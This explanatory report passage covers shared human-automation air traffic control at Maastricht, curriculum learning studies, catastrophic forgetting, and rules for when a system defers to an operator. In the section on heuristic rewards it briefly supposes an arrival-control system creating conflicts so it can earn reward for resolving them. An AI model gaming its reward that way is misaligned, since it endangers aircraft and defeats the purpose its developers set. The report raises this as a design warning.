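The Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre has the most developed plan for dividing air traffic in this way. The centre belongs to Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, and controls flights above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and north-western Germany. Under the plan, software called ARGOS (the ATC Real Groundbreaking Operational System) would handle "basic" flights, which need little attention, and controllers would handle the others. The plan assigns whole flights, so ARGOS would make all the routine decisions about a basic flight, from detecting conflicts to sending instructions.

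Verkade, in *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control*, describes a rule that Maastricht has tried out for identifying basic flights. The program applies it at a set time before a flight enters the sector:

- If the aircraft can't exchange text messages with the ground by datalink, the flight goes to a controller.
- Otherwise, the program predicts how many other flights will come within 8 nautical miles and 1,000 feet of it. It uses the flight plan, and also the shortcuts that controllers have given similar flights in the past.
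- A flight with two or more of these interactions goes to a controller, and a flight with none is basic.
- A flight with exactly one interaction is basic only if the other flight is basic too.

The result then applies to the flight's whole crossing of the sector. An earlier version of the rule also excluded any flight whose route and destination matched those of past flights that had received a shortcut. Maastricht dropped this condition because it would have excluded more than 95 percent of flights in the sector examined. Verkade could not obtain the share of flights that the final rule classed as basic.

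Giving the machine even a large share of flights might save controllers little work. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers in the 1990s had already proposed separating out the flights that need no action. This gave limited relief, because controllers pay little attention to those flights anyway. The paper concludes that the machine should also take some flights that need active control, but these are harder to identify and automate.

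### What controllers chose to hand over

At TU Delft, de Rooij tested the idea in a simulator with Maastricht's controllers. In an exploratory experiment, six of them each worked for 90 minutes on the same traffic, with 15 to 30 flights in the airspace at a time. They could hand any flight to a computer and take it back whenever they liked. The computer kept its own flights apart by changing their altitude, but it couldn't turn an aircraft or give it a shortcut. The controller had to solve any conflict between an automated flight and one of their own.

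Colours on the screen suggested who should handle each flight. For two controllers, the suggestion depended on whether the flight had to climb or descend by more than 2,000 feet. For two others, it depended on which of two sectors the flight entered first. For the fifth, the suggestion was always to keep the flight, and for the sixth, it was always to hand the flight over.

Most of the six controllers ignored the suggestions. Across all six, the computer had control for 77 percent of the total flight time but gave only 49 percent of the instructions. The controllers often took a flight for less than a minute, gave it a shortcut or a new altitude, and handed it to the computer for the rest of its crossing. Their ratings of their own workload did not correlate significantly with the share of flights they had handed over.

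All six agreed that people should handle complicated climbs and descents, and they strongly preferred to give level flights to the computer. Some thought 5,000 feet would be a better dividing line than 2,000. One controller kept control of a Beluga, a slow cargo aircraft, throughout its crossing, although it did not need to change altitude. It was flying just above airspace that Maastricht does not control, and the controller was concerned about traffic there. A rule based only on altitude changes would have put this flight in the easiest group.

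The experiment was small, and each controller saw only one set of suggestions. It also left out wind and radio calls, and the simulated pilots obeyed instantly, which probably made the computer's job easier.

In a later study, fifteen controllers rated the complexity of single flights that de Rooij had added to snapshots of real traffic. According to Verkade, overlap in altitude with other flights influenced the ratings most, although the statistical model predicted them poorly. The controllers' opinions differed, but they reliably identified the least and most complex flights, which is encouraging for a plan that begins with the easiest ones. As the plan covers more flights, however, the dividing line has to move towards the middle of the scale, where the controllers' judgements are less reliable.

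### Two controllers in one sector

In the six-controller experiment, an alert about two aircraft on a collision course surprised one controller, who was handling one of them while the computer handled the other. Automated flights were coloured blue, and the controller had not noticed the computer's aircraft among "a sea of blue" ones. All six controllers said they paid less attention to the blue flights, although they knew they were still responsible for them.

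Researchers call this a *mixed conflict*. It makes flights harder to sort than weather, because how easy a flight is to delegate depends partly on who controls the flights around it, whereas rain is the same no matter who predicts the landing time. Assigning one flight can therefore change who should control the next one.

De Rooij and colleagues describe three ways to resolve a mixed conflict. The controller can solve it, possibly by giving the computer control of both flights. The computer can propose a solution and carry it out either once the controller agrees or if the controller doesn't object in time. Or the computer can steer its own flight around the other one. This option saves the controller the most work, but moving only one of the two aircraft may not be the best solution. De Rooij also warns that the controller and the computer could keep reacting to each other's moves.

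Having fewer mixed conflicts in the first place would be better. De Rooij tried to achieve this in an experiment with fourteen controllers, who each handled the same 25 minutes of busy traffic around Brussels twice. The computer had roughly half the flights and could now give shortcuts, and the controllers could not change the allocation. In one run, de Rooij allocated flights by traffic flow. For example, a stream of flights from London that had to climb more than 5,000 feet went to the controller. In the other run, a simulation made beforehand predicted which flights would come close to one another, and de Rooij used it to keep such flights with the same party. Half the controllers did the runs in the opposite order.

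The controllers had a tool that shows how close two aircraft will come if they continue as they are, and they used it to check about 18 pairs per run with either allocation. Most of these pairs were mixed when the allocation followed flows. When it followed predicted interactions, significantly fewer were mixed and significantly more consisted of two flights under the controller's control. Controllers preferred the allocation based on predicted interactions, and it made the traffic slightly more efficient.

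The evidence on workload is weaker. Ratings differed significantly only in the last five minutes, when controllers had 63 percent of the flights under the flow-based allocation and 46 percent under the other. The difference in ratings may simply reflect the number of aircraft they had to handle. De Rooij left these minutes out of most of the other comparisons.

The experiment also had the advantage of using a simulation prepared from known traffic. A working allocator has to make its predictions while controllers are changing the flights' paths, and Verkade built one that does. One minute before a flight enters the sector, the program counts the other flights that could affect it. In the simpler version, a flight with five or more such flights goes to the controller, and the rest go to the computer. Another version mainly tries to avoid mixed interactions by giving a flight to whichever of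 the two already controls most of the flights near its path.

Verkade first ran 51 simulations with various settings and no human controller. They produced 57 conflict alerts or losses of separation, 51 of them mixed. These counts overstate the danger, because the flights assigned to the absent controller just followed their flight plans. But the version meant to reduce mixed interactions produced more of them than the simpler one. For 18 of the 70 flights, exactly half of the interactions were with each side, so assigning the flight to one side or the other made no difference to the number of mixed interactions.

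Two Maastricht controllers then tried both versions and could reallocate flights as they wished. The table gives the number of flights they moved.

| | Allocation by number of interactions | Allocation to avoid mixed interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Controller 1 | 36 of 70 (51%) | 19 of 64 (30%) |
| Controller 2 | 47 of 70 (67%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |

Neither controller trusted the allocator, and they moved some flights because they disagreed with it. Both also often solved the difficult part of a flight and then gave the rest to the computer, much as the six controllers had done. A flight that is complex while it climbs may be basic once it reaches cruising altitude. Verkade suggests that controllers might prefer to divide the work by function, with people doing the complex tasks for every flight and the computer doing the simple ones. Maastricht's rule avoids repeated handovers by classifying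 each flight once, but a flight classified as complex stays with the controller even after it becomes easy.

One mixed conflict in these trials became dangerous. Controller 1 had taken charge of an aircraft early and told it to descend to 25,000 feet. Because of a design oversight, the allocator still gave the aircraft to the computer a minute before it reached the sector. The computer sent it straight towards its exit point, on a path that converged with that of another aircraft the controller was sending up. Neither the controller nor the computer intervened. The two simulated aircraft came within 1 nautical mile at the same altitude, and were too close for almost a minute.

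Verkade had told the controllers that they were responsible for solving mixed conflicts. But the computer could also solve some of them by changing its own flight's altitude, and it did not indicate when it could not. The controller may have been waiting to see what the computer would do.

The allocator had no information about the computer's abilities either. It gave the computer flights with few interactions, even if a flight's only conflict required a turn, which the computer could not make. Any definition of "basic" that relies on what people find easy has this weakness. Bieger and Thórisson's groups depend on what the system has learned, which is the safer test. Verkade recommends first checking whether the computer can solve a flight's conflicts, and giving the flight to a person if it can't.

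### The current status of ARGOS

Maastricht plans to introduce ARGOS in three stages. ARGOS will first propose a plan for each flight, which the controller can accept or reject. It will then handle the basic flights itself, while the controller handles the others and can take any flight back. In the last stage, it will manage all the traffic and alert the controller to flights outside its "comfort zone". Only the middle stage divides flights by their features, and even then the controller remains responsible for all of them. The middle stage would already go beyond the general European goal for 2035, which is for machines to propose solutions that people then approve or change.

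Some parts of ARGOS are in use. Since 2020, the menus where controllers enter instructions have used colour to mark altitudes that other aircraft occupy. In 2024, Maastricht added a display of the headings and altitudes that will be free of conflicts for the next eight minutes. Both tools work for any flight and leave the decision to the controller. Verkade's thesis, from December 2025 or later, describes ARGOS as an aid for detecting and solving conflicts, and describes sharing traffic between ARGOS and controllers as the next step.

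## The order in which situations are taught

Developers choose a *curriculum*, the order of training, so that the system learns well. They also have to choose a deployment order, the order in which the system starts handling each kind of situation in real work, based on safety and usefulness. The two orders are easy to confuse because easy, harmless situations tend to come first in both.

Suppose a company is training a system to answer customers' messages, which fall into three groups (the numbers are invented).

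| Message | Share | Difficulty | Cost of an error | Place in training | Place in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where a parcel is | 50% | Low | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Asks to change bank details | 5% | Low | High | 2 | 3 |
| Makes a vague complaint | 45% | High | Low | 3 | 2 |

Requests to change bank details are easy to learn because customers word most of them alike, but a mistake could send a refund to a thief. Vague complaints are much harder to interpret, but a wrong guess usually leads to only one more message. The company might therefore teach the system bank requests second but have staff keep handling them until every other group has been handed over. The system has to learn a group of requests before it can handle them, but the company can then delay the handover as long as it likes, perhaps running the system in shadow mode.

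Bieger and Thórisson use their sequence of wind and rain groups to order both teaching and deployment. Their functionality-based decomposition is closer to a pure deployment order, because it also depends on where in the workflow people most want automation.

### Why easy cases might help

Starting with easy cases gives the system useful feedback sooner. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the system attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each score with the average. If one attempt in five earns 1 point and the rest earn 0, the successful attempt is 0.8 above the average and the others are 0.2 below, so the system shifts towards what it did in the successful attempt. If all five fail, every score equals the average and the system learns nothing from them.

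*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists three ways to build a curriculum. Developers can begin with easier tasks, give frequent rewards at first and sparser ones later, or start training near the end of a task. Starting near the end makes early success more likely. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row, each between two options, a system that chooses at random will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. If training starts with only the last two choices left, it will succeed about once in four.

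The system may also be able to reuse what it has learned. If it can predict landing times on calm days, it has already learned how distance and speed affect them, and only has to learn the effect of wind.

In *part-task training*, the system practises the parts of a larger task separately before combining them. A job with three decisions and ten options for each has 1,000 combinations, but a system that can learn each decision separately has only 30 options to try. *Raising AI*, by Bieger, Thórisson and Garrett, distinguishes this from simplifying the whole task. A system that generalises well might cope with the full task after learning a simplified version, but not after learning only one part. The system also has to combine the parts, and what it learned about one part may be wrong in the context of the whole.

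### From a task analysis to a curriculum

The task analysis gives a teacher most of what they need to plan a curriculum. The graph of decisions suggests an order for part-task training. In simplified arrival control, the system could first learn to predict landing times, then to detect conflicts, and finally to resolve them. Bieger and Thórisson mark blocks of functionality on a diagram of the decisions and their features to show how little the system has to learn before it is useful. A block may include a decision in only some of its situations.

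At first, ordinary code can help the system. In simplified arrival control, the code goes through the list of aircraft and picks out the pairs to compare. The teacher can later remove this help and add complications, such as noisy measurements, missing information, weather and pilots who refuse an instruction.

Bieger and Thórisson planned to test two training procedures besides part-task training. *Shaping* starts with a simplified task and gradually makes it harder, which suits groups of situations such as calm and windy days. They relate it to the psychologist Vygotsky's "zone of proximal development", the tasks just beyond what a learner can already do. *Heuristic rewarding* gives the system small rewards on the way to the final goal, such as points for capturing a piece in chess.

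These rewards can backfire. Bieger and colleagues warn that a chess player rewarded too much for captures may pass up a winning move to prolong the game and take more pieces. Bieger and Thórisson suggest rewarding an arrival system for each conflict it resolves, but the system could then create conflicts to resolve if doing so earns it more.

They expected the system to learn faster in stages but published no measurements of this. The closest thing to a test is in *Raising AI*, where a simple learning program had to find its way around a grid and solve a sliding puzzle. It needed fewer training steps when it began with easy versions of either task. Practising the tasks separately also helped when it had to do both in succession. But *Raising AI* calls these examples illustrations, "not an experimental study", and says they do not show the methods always help.

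### Learning from examples

The idea of starting small is older than the Reykjavik project. The best-known paper on the subject is *Curriculum Learning*, which Bengio and colleagues published in 2009. According to *The Order Is The Message* (2026), the 2009 paper showed that ordering training examples from easy to difficult can make a system learn faster and do better on new cases.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, tested this on a much larger scale, training more than 25,000 models to recognise images. In their design, which they trace to the 2009 paper, a program scores every image for difficulty, training begins with part of the collection, and the rest is added at a chosen pace. They tried 180 ways of setting the pace, each with the images ordered easiest first, hardest first, and at random. They compared the results with ordinary training, which draws on the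 whole collection from the start.

With the usual amount of training, about 100 passes through the images, no order was significantly better than ordinary training. Similar models learned the images in much the same order even when the images appeared at random, which may be why choosing an order didn't help significantly.

Easy-first training did help when Wu and colleagues cut training to between one and five passes, and when they deliberately mislabelled many of the images. At two of the noise levels, the best schedules left out all the mislabelled images, so the benefit came from avoiding bad data.

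When training is short, the order of the material can matter, not just the choice of material. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested this on language models, which usually see each piece of text only a few times. The researchers took the text from the successful part of an easy-first run, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. This model did better than one trained on a random selection from the full collection, but worse than the one that saw the same text in order.

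A model that predicts landing times also learns from examples, and every past arrival is an example with a known answer. If Isavia has plenty of records and enough computing time, a random order may work as well as the staged one. Easy-first training might still help if the records are noisy, for instance because controllers' instructions changed many of the landing times.

### Learning by trial and error

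The case for a curriculum is stronger when a system would otherwise never succeed. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model a map with ten branches of ten points each and asked it for the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The model never found it, even when trained with four different methods, three of which are meant to help when rewards are scarce. When half the training examples were smaller maps with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the large ones too.

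After training that included easy maps with only two branches, the model often explored just two branches of the large map and then gave up. Easy maps with very short branches didn't teach it to turn back from a dead end. But when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all the sizes, the model again learned to solve the large map. The training had to include suitable easy maps, but nobody had to order them or know in advance which ones were suitable.

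Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, found that the steps in difficulty between cases can matter a great deal. They trained a program to drive a fire engine through a simulated forest without entering burning squares. Their curriculum had six forests, ordered from easy to hard, with difficulty spread as evenly as possible. They compared it with 30 random sequences of six forests, and with the same sequences sorted by difficulty. The table shows how often the trained programs got through the hardest forest.

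| Training steps per forest | Hardest forest only | Random sequences | Random sequences, sorted | Graded curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0% | 10% | 13% | 100% |
| 50,000 | 0% | 47% | 43% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0% | 63% | 63% | 100% |

Sorting the random sequences made almost no difference, so the advantage of the graded curriculum seems to come from its choice of forests. A shorter curriculum with only the two hardest forests failed completely, but one with the three hardest succeeded. Liu and David also found that one forest was much harder to learn than their measure of difficulty suggested. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that curricula have not been popular in AI because good ones are hard to find.

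In a long task, a system may have to get through the early part before it can practise the rest. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (Ponnock and Ho, 2026) divided the first level of the video game into six segments and rearranged them. A learning program won 94.7 percent of its games with the segments in their original order, which starts with open ground and a single enemy. It won 48.5 percent with the order reversed, and four of the ten training runs failed almost entirely. Random orders averaged 89.0 percent, and one did slightly better than the original. However, the experiment changed the layout of the level, and the program played the whole level from the start of training.

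Starting near the goal avoids this problem. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to buy products in a simulated online shop. They started it near the end of a successful purchase and moved the starting point back as it improved. It then completed 68.8 percent of purchases, or 74.7 percent after further practice from the beginning of the task. A standard method without a curriculum had reached 56.8 percent in earlier work. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the backward method also requires examples of successful purchases.

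A similar approach might suit conflict resolution in arrival control, where rewards come long after the instructions that led to them. A simulator could first start aircraft a few minutes from the runway, then start them progressively farther out, using records of past arrivals as the successful examples.

Gradually lengthening a task can also prevent early mistakes from ruining the rest. *Memory-R2* (2026) describes an agent that must remember information from many separate sessions. With a curriculum that gradually added sessions, the agent scored 49.7 out of 100 for answer accuracy. When it trained on all 32 sessions from the start, errors built up in its memory and it scored 24.1.

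Order seems to matter much less when a system can already solve some of the problems. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic and logic problems, using both worked examples and reinforcement learning. They tested several schedules, and none was consistently better than random order given the same amount of training. For instance, after reinforcement learning, one small model solved 28 percent of the longest arithmetic problems if it had trained on easy ones first, and 27 percent if it had trained in random order. The random mixture also contained easy problems, so the model got useful feedback from the start.

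Mordig and colleagues compared final performance and did not study whether a curriculum speeds up training. Their result counts against the idea that easy-first training produces a better reasoner, but it doesn't settle the Reykjavik prediction, which was about speed.

Developers who use a curriculum should adjust its pace to the system's progress. In *Dense Is Not Enough* (2026), a small language model learned simulated household tasks from a larger one. Replacing an adaptive curriculum with a fixed schedule lowered the small model's success rate by 3.1 to 10.4 percentage points.

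The deployment order doesn't have to match the training order. If records of all kinds of weather are available, developers can train a system on them together, test it on each kind separately, and at first deploy it only in the kinds it handles well. They need to train in stages when the system can't learn the full task directly, or when new situations and rules appear after it has started work.

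### Forgetting what came first

Training in stages risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning a new task makes a system lose all or critical parts of what it knew about earlier ones. Neural networks are prone to this because they store what they learn in the strengths of shared connections. For example, training on windy days changes connections that the predictions for calm days also depend on. The opposite is *cumulative learning*, which Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues describe in *Cumulative Learning* as continually integrating new information into a single body of knowledge without damaging existing skills.

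Forgetting only wastes training time during development, but it can make work less safe once a system is in service. Suppose a system handles 700 arrivals a month on calm days and gets 1 percent of its predictions wrong, or 7. It then learns to handle 150 arrivals on windy days as well, but its error rate on calm days rises to 3 percent. The system now covers more arrivals, but it makes 21 wrong predictions a month in the conditions where controllers have most reason to trust it.

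*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that language models trained on logic problems in order of difficulty did relatively well on the kind they saw last, whether the order ran from easy to hard or from hard to easy. Neither order did as well overall as an even mixture, which has the advantage that the system keeps practising everything.

One remedy is *rehearsal*, or including old cases in new training. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026), models learned from sentences of increasing length. In the third stage, 90 percent of the sentences were new and 5 percent came from each of the two earlier stages. In the logic experiments, a 20 percent share of old problems helped most clearly with easier or earlier problems.

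The right amount of rehearsal depends on the purpose. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) found in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning* that easy tasks were important at first, but that developers should phase them out to keep the model from overfitting to them. That makes sense if the goal is only to perform well on hard tasks. But in staged introduction, easy cases may be most of the system's daily work, so it has to stay good at them.

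Another remedy is *freezing*, which leaves what the system has learned for an earlier task unchanged. Developers could keep the old predictor for calm days and train a separate copy for windy ones. The old predictor would keep everything it had learned but wouldn't benefit from the new training. Thórisson and colleagues note that both remedies need more memory and computing time as tasks accumulate. They describe the underlying problem as a balance between stability, which protects old knowledge, and plasticity, which lets the system learn new things.

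### Retesting earlier groups

Bieger and Thórisson require that a system learn new tasks without getting worse at old ones. To check this, developers should retest the system on every earlier group of situations each time it learns a new one, before the new version goes into service. For each group, they need test cases that they never use for training or rehearsal. They also need to check each group's result separately, because a large improvement in windy weather could hide a small decline on calm days.

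With *n* groups, this takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tests in total. Four weather groups need 10 tests, but 56 groups need 1,596, so developers would have to automate the testing. If the new version fails on an earlier group, developers can keep using the old version for that group, or add more rehearsal and test everything again. The number of cases each test needs is a statistical question, which also comes up when developers decide whether to extend automation.

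Groups that the system has learned but does not yet handle need retesting too. In the customer-service example, the system learns to change bank details before it learns to answer vague complaints, but it starts changing bank details in real work only after it has learned both. By then, its original test result for bank details would be out of date.

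## How a system decides to warn or defer

Bieger and Thórisson planned for a system to warn or defer in situations it has not learned. To do this, the system has to recognise those situations while it is working.

A system may have any of three reasons not to act: the situation is outside a boundary that developers declared in advance, the system has low confidence in its answer, or the operator is more likely to get the case right. One reason can apply without the others. A system with a 10-knot wind limit has to stop in a 12-knot wind even if its confidence is high, and a system with low confidence may still do better than the operator.

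Whether the system should warn or defer depends partly on how much time remains, because an operator can usually check an answer faster than they can work one out. Suppose checking an instruction takes 20 seconds and working one out takes 90. With five minutes left, the system can do either. With one minute left, only a warning is useful, and with ten seconds left, neither is. An operator who has not been following the case would need longer for both tasks.

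When time is that short, the system needs a response that doesn't depend on a person. *AI-in-the-Loop* (Schöning and Westerkamp, 2023) describes two. Conventional control software can take over when some value crosses a threshold, or it can stay in charge throughout while the AI system only makes small adjustments to its output within fixed limits.

### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a system that knows how likely each possible answer is. Let *p* be the highest of these probabilities. If the system acts on that answer, its chance of making an error is 1 − *p*. Count the cost of an error as 1 and the cost of a deferral as *c*. The system should defer when

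1 − *p* > *c*

Suppose a program checks pairs of aircraft for conflicts, and its users would accept ten deferrals to avoid one error. The weight of a deferral relative to an error, *c*, is then 0.10, and the program defers when its chance of error is higher than that. If it gives "conflict" a probability of 0.85, its chance of error is 0.15 and it defers. At 0.95, the chance of error is 0.05 and it acts. With only two possible answers, the more likely one always has a probability of at least 0.5, so a program with a *c* of 0.5 or more never defers.

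When a system should defer depends on a judgement about how bad errors are compared with interruptions. If an error is 10,000 times as bad as a deferral, the system has to be 99.99 percent sure before it acts.

Chow's rule is optimal in the sense that no other rule achieves the same error rate with fewer deferrals. This holds only if the probabilities are correct. A real system must estimate them, and it may be more overconfident about some answers than others. If the conflict checker reports "no conflict" too often, its developers can improve on Chow's rule by setting a stricter threshold for that answer.

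### Coverage and error

A stricter threshold lowers the error rate on the cases the system handles, but it also leaves the system handling fewer cases. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes the usual way to show this tradeoff, a graph of the error rate against the share of cases the system rejects.

Suppose the conflict checker gets 1,000 cases (the numbers are invented). It gives its answer a 99 percent probability of being right in 600 cases, 95 percent in 200, 85 percent in 120 and 60 percent in 80, and all these probabilities are correct. The last column of the table is the number of errors plus 0.10 for each deferral.

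| Confidence needed to act | Coverage | Errors by the system | Error rate on handled cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 66 | 6.6% | 66 |
| 85% | 92% | 34 | 3.7% | 42 |
| 95% | 80% | 16 | 2.0% | 36 |
| 99% | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 46 |

Chow's rule minimizes expected loss here by having the system act only when its confidence is at least 95 percent. Deferring the 80 least certain cases removes 32 errors, or one for every 2.5 deferrals. Lowering coverage, the share of cases the system decides itself, from 80 to 60 percent takes another 200 deferrals and removes only 10 more errors, or one for every 20 deferrals.

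Sometimes the operator's time limits how many cases the system can defer. If the operator can take only 80 of the 1,000 cases, the system should defer the 80 with the lowest confidence, and its users have to accept an error rate of 3.7 percent on the rest.

The error rate on the cases the system handles leaves out the operator's mistakes. At 80 percent coverage, the operator receives 200 cases, on which the system would have made 50 errors. If the operator gets 90 percent of them right, the two together make 36 errors, 16 by the system and 20 by the operator. But these are the hard cases, and an operator who gets only 70 percent of them right makes 60 errors, bringing the total to 76. The system would have made 66 if it had handled every case itself.

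### Comparing the system with the operator

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives a medical example of when a system should defer. A system that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, learns that it often misses melanomas without pigment, so it passes possible cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the system should make the prediction itself despite being unsure. For illnesses the doctor knows well, it should defer more often than it would based on its confidence alone.

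They call this approach *learning to defer*. Let *q* be the operator's chance of getting the case right. Acting has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, while deferring costs 1 − *q* for the operator's possible error plus *c* for the operator's time and the delay. The system should defer when

*q* − *p* > *c*

Suppose the system is 8 percent likely to be wrong about a case and the operator is 3 percent likely. On accuracy alone, the system should defer. But if each deferral carries a penalty equivalent to 6 percentage points of accuracy, the total is 3 + 6 = 9 points for deferring and 8 for acting, so the system should act. The two options are equal when the penalty is 5 points.

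With the same 6-point cost, Chow's rule would have the system defer, because 8 is more than 6 and the rule doesn't count the operator's errors separately. Adding the operator's 3 points to the cost of deferral would make the two rules agree. Madras and colleagues prove that this always works if the operator's expected error is the same in every case. If the operator is right 97 percent of the time on calm days and 85 percent of the time in storms, no single cost will make the rules agree in every case.

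The operator may also have information that the system lacks, such as the tone of a pilot's voice. The system can't use this information, but it can learn how often the operator is right in cases where its own data look similar.

Madras and colleagues tested the approach with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent. Learning to defer made the combined decisions more accurate, fairer or both. A system can improve fairness by deferring less often on cases from a group that the human treats unfairly, but only if it has data that reveal the unfair treatment.

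### Training the predictor with the operator in view

Developers could train a predictor, train a second model to estimate when the operator is right, and compare their outputs. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) points out that a predictor trained this way learns nothing about the operator's strengths.

They illustrate this with a predictor that can only draw a straight line between two kinds of case. The cases come from two groups, and the operator handles the larger group perfectly, but no straight line can separate the two kinds within it. If the predictor learns alone, it tries to fit both groups and probably does badly on both. If it learns together with the rule for deferring, it can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the operator. The benefit should be greatest when the model is simple or the data are limited,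 because a more capable predictor has less need to choose between the groups.

The goal of joint training is to minimise the number of errors made by whichever party handles each case. But training makes many tiny adjustments to the model, and each one usually leaves the number of errors unchanged, so the error count doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Mozannar and Sontag therefore use a *surrogate loss*, a smoother measure that falls as the model approaches the best decisions.

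Their method treats "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives every answer a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Each training example contains a situation, the right answer and the operator's answer. The loss for that example is

−log(share of the right answer) − *m* × log(share of "defer")

where *m* is 1 if the operator was right and 0 if not. When the operator was wrong, training raises only the share of the right answer, at the expense of everything else. When the operator was right, it raises the share of "defer" as well.

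Over many similar examples, the shares settle in proportion to how often each choice would have been right. In the example above, the most likely answer is right 92 percent of the time, the other answer 8 percent and the operator 97 percent. These numbers add up to 197, so each share is the corresponding number divided by 1.97. The table shows these shares and those from a more general version of the loss that includes the 6-point cost.

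| | No deferral cost | Cost of 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer | 46.7% | 48.1% |
| Other answer | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| Defer | 49.2% | 47.6% |

The system chooses the option with the largest share, so it defers in the first column and acts in the second. Mozannar and Sontag prove that their loss is *consistent*, meaning that a flexible enough model trained with it on unlimited data would make the same decisions as the ideal rule.

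Training a predictor mainly on the operator's weak points has a drawback for staged introduction. The predictor may learn little about the cases the operator handles well, which developers may want it to take over next. Mozannar and Sontag provide a setting that gives less weight in training to examples the operator got right. Developers who expect to extend the predictor's coverage might prefer to train it on all cases and accept a somewhat worse division of labour at first.

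The method also needs the operator's answer and the right answer for the same cases. For landing times, controllers could write down their own predictions and developers could compare them with the actual times. Conflict resolution is harder because several instructions may be equally good, and nobody sees what would have happened if the controller had given a different one.

### Several operators

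A control centre employs many controllers, and some handle particular cases better than others. The simplest extension gives the model a separate "defer" answer for each controller. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can go wrong.

The shares given to the model's possible answers and to the operators add up to 100 percent. With eight equally good operators, each right 97 percent of the time, the model's most likely answer gets only 10.5 percent, and each operator gets 11.1 percent. The ranking is still correct, but every operator who was right adds another term to the loss. Much of the training then goes into the operators' scores, which can make the predictor less accurate.

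Montreuil and colleagues measured the effect on a task of sorting small photographs into ten categories, with simulated experts who mostly duplicated one another. Under the standard loss, the whole system's accuracy fell from 81.5 percent with 8 experts to 71.2 percent with 32. Adding experts made the system less accurate than the predictor alone, which was right about 91 percent of the time when trained without them.

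One attempted remedy rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. This lowers the scores of all the other experts, including specialists who are rarely needed. In a synthetic test, a system trained this way never chose the specialist on cases that several experts got right.

Montreuil and colleagues instead estimate each expert's chance of being right separately, so a higher estimate for one expert does not lower the estimates for the other experts or the possible answers. Their system chose the specialist 99.4 percent of the time in the same test. On the photographs, it was right about 92 percent of the time whether it had 8, 16 or 32 experts.

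The advantage was much smaller with real people's answers, where the method scored 96.2 percent and the others scored 94.6 to 96.0 percent. The larger advantage therefore seems to depend on having many redundant experts. In another test, Montreuil and colleagues penalized the system for consulting experts, and as they raised the penalty, coverage rose from 77.4 to 93.6 percent.

Asking every expert about every training example is expensive. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method that asks at most one expert about each example. The method picks an expert at random, then checks how much the deferral rules that still fit the data disagree about that expert. The more they disagree, the more likely it is to ask the expert.

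To avoid distorting the results, the method gives more weight to answers that the program was unlikely to request. For example, an answer with a one-in-four chance of being requested counts four times. The method matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the queries. The limit on queries applies only to training and doesn't restrict how many cases the operators receive once the system is in use.

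### When the operator's skill changes

The 97 percent in the example is an average, and an operator may do better at the start of a shift than at the end. In a 2020 experiment by Alshabibi and colleagues, 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7 percent of the scans without cancer in the early morning, but only 71.7 percent in the late morning.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, built systems that account for changes in an operator's accuracy. One version learns a separate deferral score for each point in a work session. The other keeps a running memory, which includes whether the operator was right about the last deferred case whose outcome is known. Both tend to defer more while the operator is doing well and less when the operator's accuracy drops.

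Mou and colleagues tested both new versions on sequences of 50 photographs, with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. One annotator got much worse after about 30 images. For the expert based on that annotator, ordinary learning to defer was right 90.4 percent of the time, and the new versions were right 93.8 and 93.7 percent of the time. The gains for the other two were about 2 points and 1 point. When they replayed the annotators' real answers, the version with a memory had similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

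Mou and colleagues tested both versions on chest X-rays. Both raised the average AUROC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating X-rays with a condition from those without it, from 0.79 to 0.84. However, the radiologist was simulated, and they had exaggerated the effect of fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart.

Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of a session. Without any feedback about the expert's recent answers, the version with a memory did at most 0.36 points worse on the photographs. Feedback mattered more when the expert had an unexpected lapse.

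A system can measure an operator's performance only on the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired operator, it can't detect when the operator has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case occasionally to check. That seems reasonable for sorting photographs, but in air traffic control it could mean sending a difficult case to an operator the system predicts will get it wrong. A shadow exercise or a rest break would be safer. Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use the records to monitor individual workers, and that people should always be able to override the system when it takes over more of their cases.

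### Confident in conditions it has not learned

All these rules depend on probabilities learned from past cases. Suppose a predictor has learned landing times only from calm days. An aircraft is 60 km from the runway and has an airspeed of 360 km/h. The predictor divides distance by speed, as in simplified arrival control, and correctly gets 10 minutes.

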